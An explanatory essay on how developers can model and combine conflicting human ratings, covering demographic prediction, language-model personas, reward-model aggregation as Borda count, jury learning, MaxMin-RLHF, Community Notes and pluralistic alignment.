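Fleisig and colleagues tested how much background information helps predict an individual's ratings. In their dataset, five people rated the offensiveness of each online comment from 0 to 4, and each person rated 20 comments. The researchers described each rater's age, race, gender, education, politics and religion in a sentence or two. They could also add the rater's answers to a short survey, such as whether toxic posts are a problem and which kinds of site the person used. A language model then predicted the rating from the description and the comment.

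| What the model received | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.88 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.79 |
| Comment and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Comment and a code for the rater | 0.92 |

The paper reports the drop from 0.88 to 0.69 as a 22% improvement. Demographics alone account for less than half of it. The survey did just as well without questions about race or gender, probably because asking about toxic posts is close to asking for the judgement itself.

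It is less clear that the model learned anything about groups. Over 91% of the combinations of demographics and survey answers belonged to a single rater. If some of a person's 20 ratings were in the training data and others in the test, the model could have used the description to identify that person. The poor result with rater codes seems to count against this, but Fleisig and colleagues suggest that their model made poor use of codes because it was built for text. An earlier system that combined codes with demographics had an error of 0.61 on the same dataset. A model that knew only the rater's gender had an error of 1.0, worse than a model that knew nothing about the rater. An uninformative fact shouldn't raise the error that much, so some of the differences may come from how well each model happened to train.

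Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, compared real groups of raters with arbitrary ones. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. The researchers took 111,780 labels by 5,002 people from the same source and, like Davani and colleagues, gave each rater a separate output layer. They then added layers shared by raters of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they randomly shuffled people between the groups and kept the group sizes the same.

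The real groups were no more useful than the random ones. On women's labels, for example, the F1 score was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the random ones. None of the differences in the study was statistically significant. Once the model had about 20 labels from a person, adding the person's group didn't help it predict their labels. However, the study didn't test race, which Fleisig and colleagues found to be the most useful single demographic fact. It also covered toxic comments in general, and group membership might matter more for comments about the rater's own group.

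*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that included race, also tested the name-tag explanation directly. The researchers combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict each person's labels from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, from the text plus a code for the person, or from all of these.

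For new texts and familiar raters, demographics helped a little and codes helped much more. Adding demographics to the codes didn't improve the results substantially. For raters the model had never seen, demographics barely improved on the text alone. If the model had learned how, say, older women judge politeness, that knowledge should have helped with these unseen raters.

The researchers then looked at which familiar raters had benefited. Some shared their profile with many others, like the 17 white women in their fifties with college degrees who rated offensiveness, while some had a profile no one else shared. People with unique profiles gained the most, and people with common profiles gained little or nothing, so the demographics apparently substituted for the code. The researchers acknowledge that people with rare profiles may also have unusual experiences that shape their judgements,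 but that wouldn't explain why the model failed with new people.

A developer who wants to predict one person's taste therefore learns more from a few of that person's ratings than from their demographics. Fleisig and colleagues did have some success with group averages. When their model predicted the average rating by members of the group that a comment targeted, its error was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that ignored who the raters were.

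### Asking a language model to speak for a group

Recruiting people from every group is expensive, so some researchers tell a language model to answer as a member of a given group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared such answers with those of 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The questions included what it is like to belong to the group in America, and opinions on political topics such as immigration.

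The models often sounded more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. On the question about life in America, this was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for the persona with impaired vision, 16 for the non-binary persona and 23 for the white persona. The comparisons covered four models and six measures of similarity. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it "may perceive issues like immigration a bit differently" because it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that online text seldom identifies its author's group, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone writing about blind people.

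The models' answers also varied less than people's. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically fell into only about three of them. When the researchers made the model's choice of words more random, its answers became gibberish before they became as varied as people's. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to training that rewards the likeliest text. That explanation seems incomplete, because a model scores best in that training by giving each answer as often as people do, not by always giving the most common one. The later training that turns a model into an assistant may matter more. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models without this later training spread their probability fairly evenly over a five-point scale, while the assistant versions concentrated it on one or two points.

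All four models Wang tested date from 2023, and the misportrayal nearly disappeared when they labelled texts, which is closer to what an LLM judge does. But Occhipinti and colleagues found problems with labelling too. They asked 23 newer models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, with and without an instruction to judge as a member of some group. They compared each model's spread of ratings with the real group's.

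Without any instruction, the assistant models' ratings were closer to those of white annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. Telling these models to judge offensiveness as a Black person worsened their match with Black annotators as much as shifting about 30% of the ratings one step further from those annotators' ratings would have. On average, Black annotators rated the comments 0.21 points above the overall mean on a five-point scale, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.32 points. Women's ratings were almost exactly at the mean, but telling a model to judge as a woman raised its ratings by 0.16 points.

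The researchers conclude that the instructions evoke a stereotype, but their data also suggest a cruder effect, because naming almost any group raised the assistant models' ratings. This moved their offensiveness ratings further from people's but brought their politeness ratings closer, since those had started well below the human average. Only 5 of the 11 politeness instructions moved ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed from everyone else, so the improvement on politeness was mostly luck.

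Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, got better results by asking the model what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, instead of telling it to be a woman. They checked the answers against the judgements of at least 50 women per comment, and did the same for men and non-binary people. One answer from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own yes-or-no judgements. It was also more accurate than one person's guess about the group, even when that person belonged to the group.

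Matching three to five labels is a low bar, though, because a share based on so few people can easily be off by 20 percentage points. A model can be that accurate with little information about what women think. With a larger budget, real ratings soon become more accurate than the model's estimates.

The models' errors also grew as groups became narrower or rarer. On the DICES data, GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, predicted white raters' average judgements better than Black raters'. Human guessers were significantly better than most models at predicting which comments would divide men from non-binary people. Extra reasoning often made the models' predictions worse. In their written reasoning, the models shifted from estimating how many people would call a comment toxic to deciding whether it met a definition of toxicity that wasn't the group's own.

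Amin and colleagues define a group's judgement as the average of its members' judgements, and acknowledge that this leaves out disagreement within the group and any conclusions the members might reach through discussion. Under that definition, asking a model to predict a group's judgement seems safer than asking it to impersonate a member. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same texts and models, so some of the apparent difference between them may come from how they were tested.

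### Which divisions matter for chatbots

If a developer can report only a few groups separately, it helps to know where opinions differ most. HUMAINE, an evaluation of chatbots, compares people's preferences by age, ethnicity and politics. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in Britain and the United States each chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they chose the better model or declared a tie, both overall and on four specific qualities. The researchers ranked 28 models with an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows for ties and gives each model a separate adjustment for the rater's age band, ethnicity and politics.

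Age made the biggest difference to how models ranked. A model's rank in an age band differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Americans aged 18 to 34 put Mistral's Magistral Medium first, while those over 55 put it fifth. In Britain it ranked second among younger users and tenth among older ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, came first among older users in both countries.

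Ranks can exaggerate differences. Many of the lower-ranked models scored too close together to separate, so a tiny change in score could move one of them several places. Chance probably accounts for some of the 1.3 and 1.5, but it doesn't easily explain why the figure for age was higher, since the researchers collected similar numbers of comparisons for each group. Topics might explain it, because participants chose their own, as they did in PRISM. Older people may have asked more about health and younger people more about technology. The study left out gender and education. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has a commercial interest in demographic samples.

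Age may not be the most important division for other judgements. In the offensiveness ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues used, Black annotators differed noticeably from the overall average, while men and women hardly differed. A developer has to find out which groups disagree about the task at hand, rather than take the list from a study of a different one.

### Communities with rules of their own

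People also form groups around activities, such as writing horror stories or answering questions about history. Members choose to join these groups and often correct one another, so they are more likely to share a norm than people who are only grouped by age.

Online forums also produce ratings for free. To model a community's preferences, a developer can take two replies to the same question and treat the one with more votes as preferred. Older replies have had longer to collect votes, so using only pairs in which the newer reply has more is safer. These comparisons can train an ordinary reward model, or one that takes the community's name as an input and learns from many communities at once.

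Votes measure something between the average and the norm, because some people vote for what they enjoyed and others for what they think belongs on the forum. Visitors who have never posted may be able to vote too. The norm can also be missing from the data. If the moderators of a history forum delete every joke, a model trained on the surviving replies never learns that jokes are against the rules. It might then give a high score to a joke that visitors would love and the moderators would remove. To learn the norm, the developer needs the deleted replies and the moderators' reasons. The developer could also ask a sample of members separately whether they liked a reply and whether it belongs on the forum.

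### Trained writers and general readers

People with literary training form another kind of community. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual advanced degree in creative writing. Between them, the writers imitated the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages per author. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on that author's complete works.

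Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written one or, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style. Three of the MFA writers and about 20 college-educated readers from Britain and the United States judged each pair, and no writer judged their own work. Because both groups judged the same pairs, the study avoids the main weakness in the datasets that Marco and colleagues reanalysed, where experts and lay readers had rated different texts.

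The paper reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. An odds ratio of 0.13 for the trained writers sounds as if they preferred human prose by almost eight to one. But the ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Since every pair contains one of each, the second figure is just the first turned upside down, and the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, which means the writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. The other results convert in the same way:

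| Share of choices that favoured the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, ordinary chatbot | 27% | 57% |
| Closeness to the author's style, ordinary chatbot | 29% | 51% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

For ordinary chatbots, the trained writers and the general readers favoured opposite sides on quality. A publisher who used the writers' choices to predict the readers' choices would have been wrong more than half the time.

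However, the general readers' average is a poor guide to individual general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Krippendorff's alpha. For the quality of the ordinary chatbots' passages, kappa was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among the general readers, which means that two general readers judging the same pair would have agreed only about 55% of the time. The researchers attribute this to diverse tastes, which is plausible, but without repeat judgements they can't rule out that many readers were nearly indifferent or not paying much attention.

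The trained writers' higher agreement doesn't prove that they were better judges. They have the practice and comparison that Hume asked of his true judges, but they also learned to write in similar programmes, and their own colleagues wrote the human passages. They seem to have reacted partly to clichés. The more confidently an AI detector flagged a passage, the less likely they were to choose it, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers didn't show this aversion. We can't tell from the study whether they missed the clichés or noticed them and didn't mind.

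Fine-tuning removed most of these habits, and the trained writers then preferred the AI passages too. The gap between the groups on quality shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12. These trained writers therefore preferred human prose only when the alternative came from an ordinary 2024 chatbot, and a system that had learned "trained writers prefer human prose" as a fixed fact would have wrongly predicted their preference on the fine-tuned passages.

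## How should conflicting ratings be weighted and combined?

Any system that gives a single verdict to people who disagree needs a rule for combining their ratings. For example, a publisher may know that trained writers and general readers prefer different passages but still have to print only one. Developers who pool everyone's comparisons are already using such a rule, often without knowing what it is.

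### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks items by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each item by its average chance of winning against the other items. Summing the chances gives the same order.

Suppose the three casual readers rank three stories A, B, C, and the two editors rank them B, C, A. If every reader compares every pair, the stories win these shares of their comparisons:

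| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Story B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Story C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B comes first, although 60% of the readers prefer A to B.

This happens because the fitting process adjusts the scores until each story's predicted total of wins against all its opponents matches its actual total. A higher score raises a story's predicted chance against every opponent, so the story with the most wins must get the highest score. If C's score is set at 0, the best fit gives A 1.24 and B 1.55, which predicts that A beats B 42% of the time, but A actually wins 60% of the time. No set of scores could match all three results, because everyone ranks B above C and yet A does equally well against both.

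The outcome also depends on which stories are in the dataset. If C were missing, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. A developer can therefore reverse the order of two good stories by adding a weaker one. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often. In real datasets they don't, so a story's score also depends on which stories it was compared with.

Whether B is the wrong winner depends on how strongly people feel. Here are two sets of enjoyment scores out of 10 that produce exactly the same comparisons:

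| Casual readers' enjoyment of A, B, C | Editors' enjoyment of A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 8, 10, 9 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

Choosing B is good if the scores are those in the top row, because the casual readers lose very little and the editors avoid a story they hate, but bad if they are those in the bottom row, because the casual readers give up a story they love to spare the editors a minor disappointment. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank items correctly by average enjoyment from comparisons alone. Pooling does produce the correct ranking under some conditions, for instance if opinions about every item vary around its average in the same way.

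Their example of a fault involves a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. Suppose this information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of users who need it and takes one point from each of the other 80%. Including it gains 1.2 points per user on average, but when users compare answers with and without it, 80% prefer the one without, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

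Borda count uses only an item's place in each person's ranking, so it can treat a ruinous outcome and a slightly annoying one the same if each is ranked last. However, this also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous.

### How much satisfaction can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly a combining rule can do in the worst case. They suppose that each person would get some satisfaction u, between 0 and 1, from each response, and prefers x to y with probability

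σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))).

β measures how reliably people choose what satisfies them more. A rule's distortion is the highest achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that the rule delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the rule could deliver as little as half the achievable average.

The best distortion that any rule can guarantee is

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

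and Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this. For three values of β, the formulas give:

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.0 | 25 |

The limit applies to all rules when there are many options and each person supplies one comparison, and to most standard voting rules when people supply more. An example with β = 5 shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 20% of readers get a satisfaction of 1 from one unusual story and 0 from any other, while the remaining 80% get 0 from the unusual story and 0.1 from each of the others. The unusual story then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other story, so no rule can distinguish it from the others. Yet its average satisfaction is 0.2, compared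 with 0.08 for the rest.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat more than half the time. With the three stories, it always chooses A, because A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. The method can still give a worse result in some cases. For example, A is the worse choice if the readers' enjoyment is as in the top row of the earlier table.

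RLHF can do much worse than Borda count because it also penalises the language model for drifting from its starting point. Suppose β is 5 and there are three possible responses, X, Y and Z. For 97% of users, Z is worth 1, X is worth 0.2 and Y is worth 0. For the other 3%, Y is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. X beats Y in 71% of direct comparisons. But if raters almost always see X or Y beside Z, Y wins 3.6% of its comparisons and X wins 3.2%, so Y gets a higher score than X. If the language model hardly ever wrote Z before training, the penalty keeps Z rare, and training mainly shifts the model from X to Y. Average satisfaction ends up near 0.03, when it could have been about 0.19.

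Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with β. Their proof relies on a large mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those the model normally writes, and they don't know whether RLHF does as badly without one. The InstructGPT contractors ranked the model's own responses, so a mismatch this large seems unlikely there.

The findings also apply to Chatbot Arena, the LMSYS site where visitors compare chatbots, because its leaderboard fits the same formula to everyone's votes. The top model could in principle satisfy the average user much less than a lower-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, which could distort the ranking further. The paper gives limits on what could happen but doesn't estimate how wrong any actual leaderboard is.

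### Choosing a jury

A developer who has kept rater codes can decide how much influence each group has, instead of leaving it to who happened to supply ratings. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that does this in four steps:

1. Model every rater. A neural network combines the text of a comment with a rater vector and the rater's demographic groups, and predicts how toxic that person would find the comment, from 0 to 4.
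2. Allot the seats. The developer describes who should fill each of 12 seats, such as six women and six men, or names particular raters.
3. Sample juries. The system randomly picks raters who fit the seats, predicts their ratings and takes the mean. It does this 100 times with different raters.
4. Take the median of the 100 means. In the researchers' tests, a median of at least 1, which stands for "slightly toxic", made the verdict "toxic".

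If five sampled juries gave a comment means of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, the median would be 1.1. The jury with a mean of 3.0 may include someone whose rating the model predicted badly, and using the median limits that jury's effect. The median wouldn't help if the model's predictions for a whole group were wrong in the same direction. The system also shows how the juries split, here three to two, so the developer can see that the verdict is close.

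The researchers trained the jury system on the dataset of 107,620 comments that Fleisig and colleagues later used. Its mean absolute error in predicting individual raters' judgements was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. The standard classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than others, with an error of 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. The jury system's errors for those groups were 0.62 and 0.65.

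The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform by choosing each juror's gender, race and politics. They analysed 16 of the juries, because two moderators had misunderstood one of the options. The share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's raters. The system predicted the jurors' ratings with an error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. On average, the juries reversed the standard classifier's verdict on about 14% of comments, which tended to be those that raters disagreed about most.

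The choice of jurors may not explain all of these changes. The jury system is a different and more accurate model, so it would probably have reversed some verdicts even with a jury that matched the dataset. Comparing the moderators' juries with such a jury in the same system would isolate the effect of juror choice. No real community was asked in the study whether the new verdicts were better.

Changing one juror can reverse the verdict in a close case. Suppose the system predicts that women would rate a comment's toxicity 1.4 on average and men 0.7. A jury of six women and six men would give it 1.05, which counts as toxic, but replacing one woman with a man would lower the score to 0.99, which doesn't. Gordon and colleagues use this kind of calculation to find the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict. This helps people see how much the verdict depends on who is on the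 jury, but it would also help a developer find a jury that gives the result they want.

In the paper, whoever builds the classifier chooses the jury's composition, although the researchers recommend involving the people it affects, publishing the composition and letting anyone try out other juries. They compare this to American courts, where lawyers can object if the other side removes jurors for improper reasons. Fixing the composition before looking at any verdicts would also help.

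The answer also depends on why the jurors are consulted. On Coyne's account, if raters extend the designers' judgement, the designers can pick whoever judges most as they would. If raters supply evidence, they should have expertise or belong to the community whose views the system is estimating. But if the verdict should have authority, the raters must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the company must have agreed to be bound by their verdict. Most of the moderators wanted a diverse jury, and many gave extra seats to groups attacked in the comments. That may improve the evidence, but on Coyne's account a jury picked by one moderator has no authority to settle what a community allows.

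### Protecting the worst-off group

Allotting seats still lets a majority on the jury outvote everyone else. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training a language model to make its least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Their method first sorts raters into groups by taste. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters and repeats. It then trains the language model to maximise

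(lowest average reward of any group) − (penalty for drifting from the starting model).

At each step, the algorithm finds the group that is currently worst off and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

The researchers also measured how a single pooled reward model treats a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences, and varied the size of the groups:

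| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

With a ratio of only 2 to 1, the pooled model predicted the minority's choices no better than a coin flip.

Language models trained for the worst-off group of raters did better for the minority. Across three datasets, their replies beat the starting model's 56% to 60% of the time by the minority's standard, compared with 45% or 46% for models trained on pooled ratings, with ten majority raters for every minority rater. The majority's results barely changed. However, the models trained for the worst-off group seem to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group. Their advantage for the minority was only 2 to 8 percentage points over a pooled model that also learned from equal numbers. The test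 used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. These preferences were easy to reconcile because a single review can satisfy both.

When no response suits everyone, the rule can greatly lower the average rating because it doesn't account for group size. Suppose one style of reply is worth 9 points to 99% of users and 3 points to the other 1%, while another is worth 4 points to everyone. The rule selects the second style, which gives each person in the small group one more point, gives everyone else five fewer, and lowers the average from 8.94 to 4. A developer could limit this by ignoring groups below a certain size or by giving the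 average some weight too, but would then have to decide how small a group must be before its ratings no longer determine the outcome.

The rule also requires comparing scores from different reward models, although only differences between scores from the same model are meaningful. Adding ten to every score for one group preserves those differences but can change which group looks worst off, so the result depends partly on how the developer puts the reward models on a common scale.

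Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a similarly cautious rule that doesn't require anyone to identify groups. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, and the range is wide when the training data conflict. They trained it on Anthropic's preference data, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but left out the labels showing which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Using a score near the bottom of each response's predicted range lowered this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This caution makes sense for dangerous instructions, but the same rule would give a low score to any story that some readers love and others hate.

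### Rewarding agreement across a divide

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, favours what people on both sides of a divide support. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have launched similar programmes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm, which dates from when X was still called Twitter. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful, as

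rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

- μ is the general level of ratings across all users and notes.
- i_u is the user's leniency, which is high for someone who calls most notes helpful.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the user and the note on a single scale. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero, and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the helpfulness that remains once the other terms have explained what they can. This is the note's score.

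The algorithm finds the scale that best explains which raters agree with each other, without being given their politics. It shows a note publicly if i_n is at least 0.40, labels it unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or less, and otherwise marks it as needing more ratings.

When fitting the formula, the algorithm penalises large values, and the penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on the viewpoints. It therefore explains a rating by shared viewpoint wherever it can. Suppose the general level is 0.4, everyone is equally lenient, and users on the two sides have viewpoints of 0.8 and −0.8. The fitted values for three notes would be roughly:

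| Who found the note helpful | Note's viewpoint | Note's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on both sides | 0 | 0.52 | Shown |
| Everyone on one side, with no ratings from the other | 0.55 | 0.14 | Needs more ratings |
| Everyone on one side and nobody on the other | 0.60 | 0.09 | Needs more ratings |

A thousand more helpful ratings from one side wouldn't get the second note shown.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm in survey experiments on Twitter users. People who saw a misleading post with a note that the algorithm had chosen were 41% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by an earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, the figure was 22%. The researchers used this survey to choose between algorithms, so it probably overstates the effect of the one they chose. The algorithm's figure was 26% in a later survey,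 which also included notes that scored too low for public display. Republicans found the algorithm's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than those from simpler rules, and Democrats about 3 points.

The drawback is a bias against anything that only one side values. A note can be accurate and important and still stay hidden because it embarrasses one side. The bias would be stronger for matters of taste. If the main divide among readers were between horror fans and everyone else, the algorithm would attribute the fans' love of a horror story to their shared viewpoint, and the story would score below one that both sides found pleasant. The algorithm suits a platform that has to show everybody the same note, but it would be a poor way to recommend stories to horror fans.

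The single scale also protects only the groups it separates. If politics is the main divide, blind users who can't read a note's linked image are spread across both sides, and their complaints count as a few ordinary low ratings. Wojcik and colleagues found that a second scale added little explanatory power, but their dataset was small.

After a first round of scoring, the algorithm also drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time. Together with a check on the notes that raters had written, this removed about half of the raters and ratings. The agreement test is likely to remove careful users with an unusual idea of what makes a note helpful, as well as careless users.

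### Raters who misreport

Once ratings decide something people care about, some raters will give false answers to influence the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives raters a reason to do this. With the three stories, B won by 1.4 to 1.2 although the casual readers preferred A. In a larger group with the same proportions, some of A's supporters could pretend to prefer C to B. Each false answer moves a win from B to C. If just over a third of A's supporters do this, B drops below 1.2 and A wins.

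The editors might then retaliate. If all the casual readers report A, C, B and all the editors report C, B, A, the totals are 1.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 1.4 for C, so C wins even though every reader actually prefers B to C.

Changing the rule doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in voting theory shows that if a rule picks one winner without using chance, and three or more options can win, then someone will sometimes gain by misreporting, unless one voter decides everything. However, some rules are easier to exploit than others. A rater can raise the mean by giving a 5 instead of a 4, but this often wouldn't change the median. A rule that protects the worst-off group may be especially vulnerable, because a few people could gain great influence by posing as a separate, dissatisfied group.

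Users of a political platform have more reason to lie about their preferences than contractors who rank chatbot replies for an hourly wage, who have little. Columbia Journalism Review reported that a note correcting a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy was rated helpful within about three hours. The account that had posted the story then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. The appeal may not have caused the change, but researchers found at least 20 other cases in which this channel or another one had urged subscribers to rate notes.

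Requiring agreement across a divide makes such campaigns harder for one side to win, but new accounts remain a weakness. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the algorithm treats new raters as neutral until it has enough of their ratings to place them. A partisan with a new account therefore looks like an impartial rater whose opinion should count.

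They propose adding one number per rater, ρ_u, and multiplying i_n in the formula by it. The number is high if a rater's judgements follow the notes' estimated quality once viewpoint is taken into account, and near zero if they don't. Raters with a low ρ_u have little influence on a note's score. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the new formula needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. Simulated attacks also changed its scores much less.

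Nobody knows the notes' true quality, so Goyal and colleagues estimate it from the ratings. This makes a rater with a sincere but unusual standard look unreliable, as in Dawid and Skene's model. Treating that rater as unreliable may be acceptable when judging whether a note adds accurate context, but when judging whether a story is good, it could remove disagreement that the developer wanted to record.

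Developers can also use simpler defences. Assigning items to raters at random, instead of letting them choose, makes it harder for a group to target one item. Hiding other people's ratings until a rater has answered prevents copying. Giving each rater a persistent code helps reveal accounts that always act together.

### Answers other than a single verdict

A moderator has to leave a comment up or take it down, so some rule must produce one answer. A chatbot that gives advice often has more freedom. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways in which a system can represent people who disagree:

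- It can show the range of reasonable answers. They call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, a term for the political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- It can let the user choose a perspective, and then answer faithfully from it. They call this steerable pluralism.
- It can match the population's spread of answers, so that it gives each answer as often as people do. They call this distributional pluralism.

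Five readers rated the story 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1. A system that shows the range might say, "Casual readers will probably enjoy this, but editors may not". If the system offers a choice of perspective, the user could ask how editors would rate the story and get about 1.5. A system that matches the spread would answer 5 40% of the time, and 4, 2 and 1 20% of the time each.

Showing the range of reasonable answers suits advice, because it gives users something to think about instead of a confident answer that another run might contradict. But someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest requiring evidence for an answer or support from a significant part of the population. This requirement could exclude a small group with a good point, but if the threshold is too low, a fringe view can seem as credible as a well-supported one. They also suggest stating how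 much support each answer has. That would help with the story too, since "some liked it and some didn't" is true of almost any book. Feedback from users may already push chatbots towards presenting several perspectives, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to do this directly.

Letting users choose a perspective comes closest to an indexed judgement, because the user names the standard. The developer still has to decide which perspectives to offer, and may want to refuse some, such as a hate group's. Broad choices like "judge this as a woman would" also risk producing the stereotypes that researchers have found when language models impersonate groups. And a system can give the expected answer without applying the chosen standard. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared language models on decisions by different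 organisations, and found that in one area, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well their reasoning matched the organisation's own. Such models might give different answers in a new kind of case, so a developer should check how a system weighs an item's qualities as well as its verdicts.

Matching the spread is useful for simulating a survey or estimating how an audience will divide. It is less useful to one person who wants advice, because the answer they get depends on chance. It also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. The developer also has to name a population, which is difficult for a chatbot with users all over the world. Sorensen and colleagues report evidence that the usual training with human feedback may make a model's answers match a population's spread less well. A developer who wants to report how readers would divide may therefore do better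 to predict and state the shares, as in "60% of readers would give this 4 or more", than to have a chatbot answer as a randomly chosen reader.

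## Which judgements should not be made relative to a rater?

Reporting how readers divide makes sense for a story but not for a proof. If six of ten mathematicians accept a proof and four reject it, one group is wrong, and the vote is only evidence about which one.

A rough test is to imagine that every rater changed their mind overnight and nothing else changed:

- "This proof is valid." A missing step would still be missing.
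- "This essay is well argued." If the conclusion didn't follow from the premises yesterday, it wouldn't follow today.
- "This joke is cruel." A joke that humiliates someone would go on humiliating them, however many listeners started to laugh.
- "This soup is too salty." If everyone woke up with a taste for salt, nothing would be left of the complaint.

Most of these verdicts are mixed, though, and a developer can often split them:

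| Verdict | What holds for everyone | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is valid | Whether each step follows from the axioms | Whether the proof is elegant or the result interesting |
| The essay is well argued | Whether the facts are right and the conclusion follows | Which premises a reader accepts, and how much thoroughness matters compared with brevity |
| The joke is cruel | Whom it mocks, and whether it hurts them | Whether it is funny |
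| The soup is too salty | How much salt it contains | How much salt someone likes |

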